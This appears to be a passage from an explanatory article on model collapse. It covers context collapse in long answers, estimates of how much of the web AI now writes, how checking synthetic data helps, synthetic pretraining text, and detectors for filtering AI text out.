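A model also reads its own answer as it writes it. Ott suggests that this can cause a related decline, "context collapse", in long answers. The example in Ott's thesis is an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model working on a school maths problem about the profit from renovating a house. Its answer starts by restating the prices and raising the question of what a 150% increase means, but ends with unfinished words and fragments about dice and a survey.

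Ott attributes the breakdown to poorly grounded text that builds up in the context and makes later text worse. This is plausible, and the running-total experiments measured a similar effect of earlier errors (self-conditioning). But the thesis gives only one example and no measurements. A small model can also break down because of its sampling settings, or because the software cut the original question from an overlong context. To separate these causes, someone could replace the faulty part of the answer with sound reasoning of the same length and see whether the model recovers.

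Even if Ott is right about the cause, the process differs from model collapse. The weights don't change, so the model is as capable as before once the user clears the context. The original question usually stays in the context, somewhat as the original data stays in the training set in the accumulate regime. Nothing corresponds exactly to the refitting that shrank the bell curve, where each round estimated a new distribution from a limited sample. The closest equivalent may be source inference, if reading its own confused text makes a model more likely to continue writing as a confused author would.

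Repeatedly passing text through an unchanged model doesn't have to reduce variety either. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies what happens when a model's output becomes its next input, with the same prompt and settings each time. Its analysis doesn't rule out an increase in sentence variety.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) uses "context collapse" in a different sense, for when a model has to rewrite all its accumulated notes at every step and compresses them into a much shorter summary, losing useful details. The remedy there is to keep the old notes, whereas in Ott's example it would be to delete the faulty text.

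## Has AI-written text on the web made newer models worse?

AI-written text hasn't made newer models worse overall. Their scores on most tests kept rising through late 2026, while the share of AI text on the web grew quickly. But we can't tell from rising scores whether the models would have been even better without that text, or whether they lost some variety or rare knowledge.

### How much of the web do models write?

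Common Crawl, a nonprofit, takes a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month, and many developers use its archive for pretraining. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

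Their main detector is a small language model fine-tuned to tell human text from AI text. It flags some human pages by mistake and misses some AI pages, so the share of pages it flags isn't the true share. If *θ* is the true share, then

flagged share = *θ* × (detection rate) + (1 − *θ*) × (false-positive rate)

*θ* = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

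The detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI text. It caught about 72.5% of AI-written English texts in tests that didn't overlap with its training data. At these rates, if it flags 27% of pages, the true share of AI-written pages is (0.27 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 33%. The full calculation also adjusts for page length, type of site and other factors.

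The researchers give a range of 22.9% to 24.4% for their main estimate, but the real uncertainty is probably larger. The detector caught only 36.3% of AI text in languages other than English, and most non-English pages were in languages the tests didn't cover. The team also ran a second detector on the English pages, but it was barely better than chance on real web pages. Even after correction, the estimates for 2019 range from 0.8% to 4.9% for different groups of sites, which suggests errors of a few points.

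Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same detector and archive for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, but found signs of AI writing on only 10% of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages a month later. Pew didn't correct for missed AI text, but correcting for a detection rate of 72.5% would raise its figure only to about 13%, so most of the gap must come from other choices. Pew's cutoff was effectively stricter, flagging only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

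The share is higher among recent pages. Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing on 35% of the pages whose recorded publication date was after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages have such a date, and Pew warns that they aren't a random sample. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used the Internet Archive and a commercial detector and found a similar share, about 35%, for English websites that were new in the first half of 2025.

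Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses, and on 11.6% of pages on the most-linked ones. The estimate is 29.5% for .com addresses and about 6% for .edu and .gov. A developer who favours well-linked and institutional sites would therefore train on less AI text than the average suggests.

### How real training differs from the collapse experiments

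Developers still have older snapshots of the web, so their situation is closer to the accumulate regime than to the replace regime, which gave the worst results. At the growth rates above, if a developer took equal amounts of text from every snapshot since 2019, roughly 6% or 7% of it would be AI-written.

People also discard models' bad answers, edit others and publish the ones they like, and developers then filter the web text before training on it. The AI-written text online comes from many different models, and Dolezal and colleagues note that it's an open question whether collapse also happens when models learn from a mixture of other models' outputs rather than from those of their own earlier versions.

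Later models are usually larger than earlier ones and are trained differently. Much of their training now happens after pretraining, on newly generated data or feedback from tasks, and Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to have little effect on this later training.

These differences make a severe collapse unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller harm, because a model might still learn less from a page of AI text than from the human-written page it replaced.

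### Why it helps to check the outputs

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argued in *Beyond Model Collapse* that developers can avoid collapse by checking synthetic data, since recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker keeps 54 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so about 87% of the resulting data (54/62) is right. The table shows how this percentage changes if the checker accepts more of the wrong answers.

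| Wrong answers accepted | Answers kept out of 100 | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54 | 100% |
| 20% | 62 | 87% |
| 50% | 74 | 73% |
| 80% | 86 | 63% |
| 90% | 90 | 60% |

In the last row, the checker is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, so checking doesn't improve the data. This could happen if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers.

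Feng and colleagues prove that with yes-or-no questions, unlimited data and certain other conditions, a model can learn the task perfectly as long as the checker keeps more right answers than wrong ones. If *p* is the share of wrong answers before checking, and the checker accepts right answers with probability *φ* and wrong ones with probability *ψ*, the condition is

(1 − *p*)*φ* > *pψ*, or *p* < 1 / (1 + *ψ*/*φ*)

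With the checker from the example, the limit is 1 / (1 + 0.2/0.9), or about 82% wrong answers. Real data sets are finite, so this is a best case.

They also trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, a standard problem in linear algebra. Its first answer was right 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the one it gave the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time, so it often produced a right answer without ranking it first. A new model trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the original. When a perfect checker selected the training answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

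A stronger model isn't always better at selecting training data. In a test on news summaries written by Llama 2, researchers used Llama 3 to choose which summaries to train on. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but training on its choices worked about as well as training on a random selection. Llama 2's choices worked better, possibly because it favoured summaries that were easy to learn from.

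In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove for linear regression that a model repeatedly retrained on checked outputs converges on the checker's estimate. For example, suppose the true value is 10 and the checker's estimate is 10.5. A model that starts at 12 improves until it reaches 10.5, but one that starts at 10.1 gets worse because it also moves toward 10.5. A stricter checker changes how fast the model converges, but not the value it converges on.

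The early gains can still be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own outputs. Its digits degraded badly without a checker, but with one they looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reports that in some settings, training on checked synthetic data has even worked better than training on the full set of human-written data.

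But checking can reduce variety while it improves accuracy. Suppose 10% of a model's right answers are unusual, and the checker accepts 45% of these and 95% of the ordinary ones. It still accepts 90% of right answers overall, as in the first example, but only 5% of the right answers it accepts are unusual. Each further round with the same checker would reduce that share again.

### Synthetic text made for pretraining

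Developers also add model-written text to pretraining data on purpose. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* describes one of the largest public tests of this, in which researchers, most of them at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text, both written by a 7-billion-parameter model. The first kind was web pages rephrased either in clear, encyclopedia-like English or as questions and answers. The second was new textbook chapters about topics taken from the web.

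They measured each model's loss on 15 collections of held-out text. The table compares models of 1 billion parameters with one trained on web text alone.

| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Only rephrased text | No clear advantage |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Only textbooks | Notably worse |
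| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small training runs and rose in larger ones. So the harm from textbooks came mainly from using too many of them or having too little data overall.

To predict results for larger training runs, the researchers fitted the formula

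loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

where *N* is the model's size, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other letters are constants fitted to each mixture. *Strong Model Collapse* suggests that adding synthetic data should raise this minimum, but *E* was lower for every mixture than for web text alone.

One reason may be that the theory compares synthetic data with perfectly representative real data, whereas the web text here was unfiltered, so a rephrased page could easily be better training material than the original. Carefully filtered human text would have been a harder comparison. The values of *E* are also extrapolations far beyond the models the researchers trained, and the advantage of adding textbooks seemed to shrink as models grew.

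Using a stronger model to rephrase text helped only up to a point. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was better for training than text from a 3-billion-parameter one. But text from the 70-billion-parameter version was no better than the 8-billion-parameter model's, and in the encyclopedia-like style it was consistently worse.

Large developers now use this kind of data routinely. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes the chip company NVIDIA's software for producing it, and reports that rephrased and expanded web text commonly supplies tens of billions to trillions of pretraining tokens. NVIDIA also trained its Nemotron 3 models on synthetic data for code, scientific reasoning, database queries, web search and tool use. The software lets developers control the mix of topics and reject outputs that fail a check, which addresses two of the main causes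 of collapse.

This is evidence that synthetic text can help when a developer chooses it carefully. It is much weaker evidence about AI text that a crawler picks up by accident, because that text may be unchecked and may repeat what thousands of other pages already contain.

### What rising scores can't show

Suppose a new model scores 80 on a test where its predecessor scored 70, and the developer used ten times as much computing power. Without AI text from the web, the new model might have scored 83, which would mean the text lowered its score by 3 points, or 78, which would mean the text raised it by 2. The published scores would be the same in both cases.

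A direct test would be to train two identical models, one on unfiltered web text from 2021 and the other on an equal amount from 2026. AI text wouldn't be the only difference, because the newer pages also describe newer events and tend to be longer. The share of pages with at least 300 words rose from 49% to 54% over the period that Visokay and colleagues studied. A third model could train on the 2026 text with the pages that a detector flags removed, and a fourth with the same number of random pages removed. If the third did better than the fourth, the flagged pages were probably worse training material than the rest.

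Average scores can also hide a loss of rare knowledge. If rare facts make up 1% of a test and a model forgets half of them, its score falls by only half a point, and other improvements can easily offset that. To find such a loss, researchers would have to test facts that appear on very few pages and compare models trained with and without AI text.

There are some signs that models could lose rare knowledge. In the Meta study, synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than web text, and models were worse at predicting words that were rare or missing in their training data. But ordinary web text had gaps too, and its wider vocabulary didn't lead to better results overall. According to the study, Microsoft's developers said the heavy use of synthetic text in training Phi-4 improved its reasoning, but acknowledged weaker factual grounding and a higher risk of invented facts.

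The evidence on variety is mostly about the web rather than models. Dolezal and colleagues measured how similar pages were to one another in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. AI pages averaged 0.070 and other pages 0.053. The AI average is 33% higher, but both figures are low because random web pages have little in common. Part of the difference may come from what people use AI to write. If they use it mostly for marketing, AI pages will resemble one another however varied the model's writing is.

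They found no significant drop in factual accuracy or variety of style as the share of AI text rose, but this is only weak evidence that neither dropped. With only 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to be above about 0.34 to count as significant. The correlation between the share of AI text and similarity of style was 0.24, in the direction of less variety.

Some habits of style have clearly spread. In Pew's samples of web pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in the first half of 2026. Newer models may learn this style from the web, but that alone wouldn't make them less capable.

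### Can developers filter AI text out?

A developer could run a detector on every page and discard the ones it flags. At the detector's error rates for English-only pages, this would reduce the AI share from about 33% to 12% and discard 4.5% of the human-written pages. The detector flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mix English with another language, so filtering mixed-language pages would remove more than a quarter of the human-written ones.

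Another approach is to score a whole collection, so that errors on single pages partly cancel out. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, measure three things: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly word sequences become rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. AI text tends to have a smaller vocabulary, fewer rare sequences and less disagreement. The score is the distance between a collection and typical human text:

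*s* = √[(*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)]

Here *f* contains the three measurements, *μ* contains their averages in human text, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. Because of Σ, a difference counts for less if human texts often differ in that way.

The score ranked collections by how much AI text they contained, even when the text came from model families the researchers had held out. Setting a cutoff was harder. The simplest method flagged clean collections about four times as often as intended, although a better method came close to the intended rate. Legal documents, medical notes and program code are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged, because people write them in a repetitive way.

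The method also needs a sample of text known to be human-written, such as pages from before these models were widely used. That sample becomes less representative as language and topics change. The researchers tested only small models and English text, and they didn't test text from several generations of models trained on one another's output.

It's also unclear whether filtering would improve a model. When Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned models on contaminated text, they saw no drop in accuracy they could attribute to the contamination, so filtering had no such loss to repair. They also warn that a developer who removes a larger share of the text than AI actually wrote will lose good human text.
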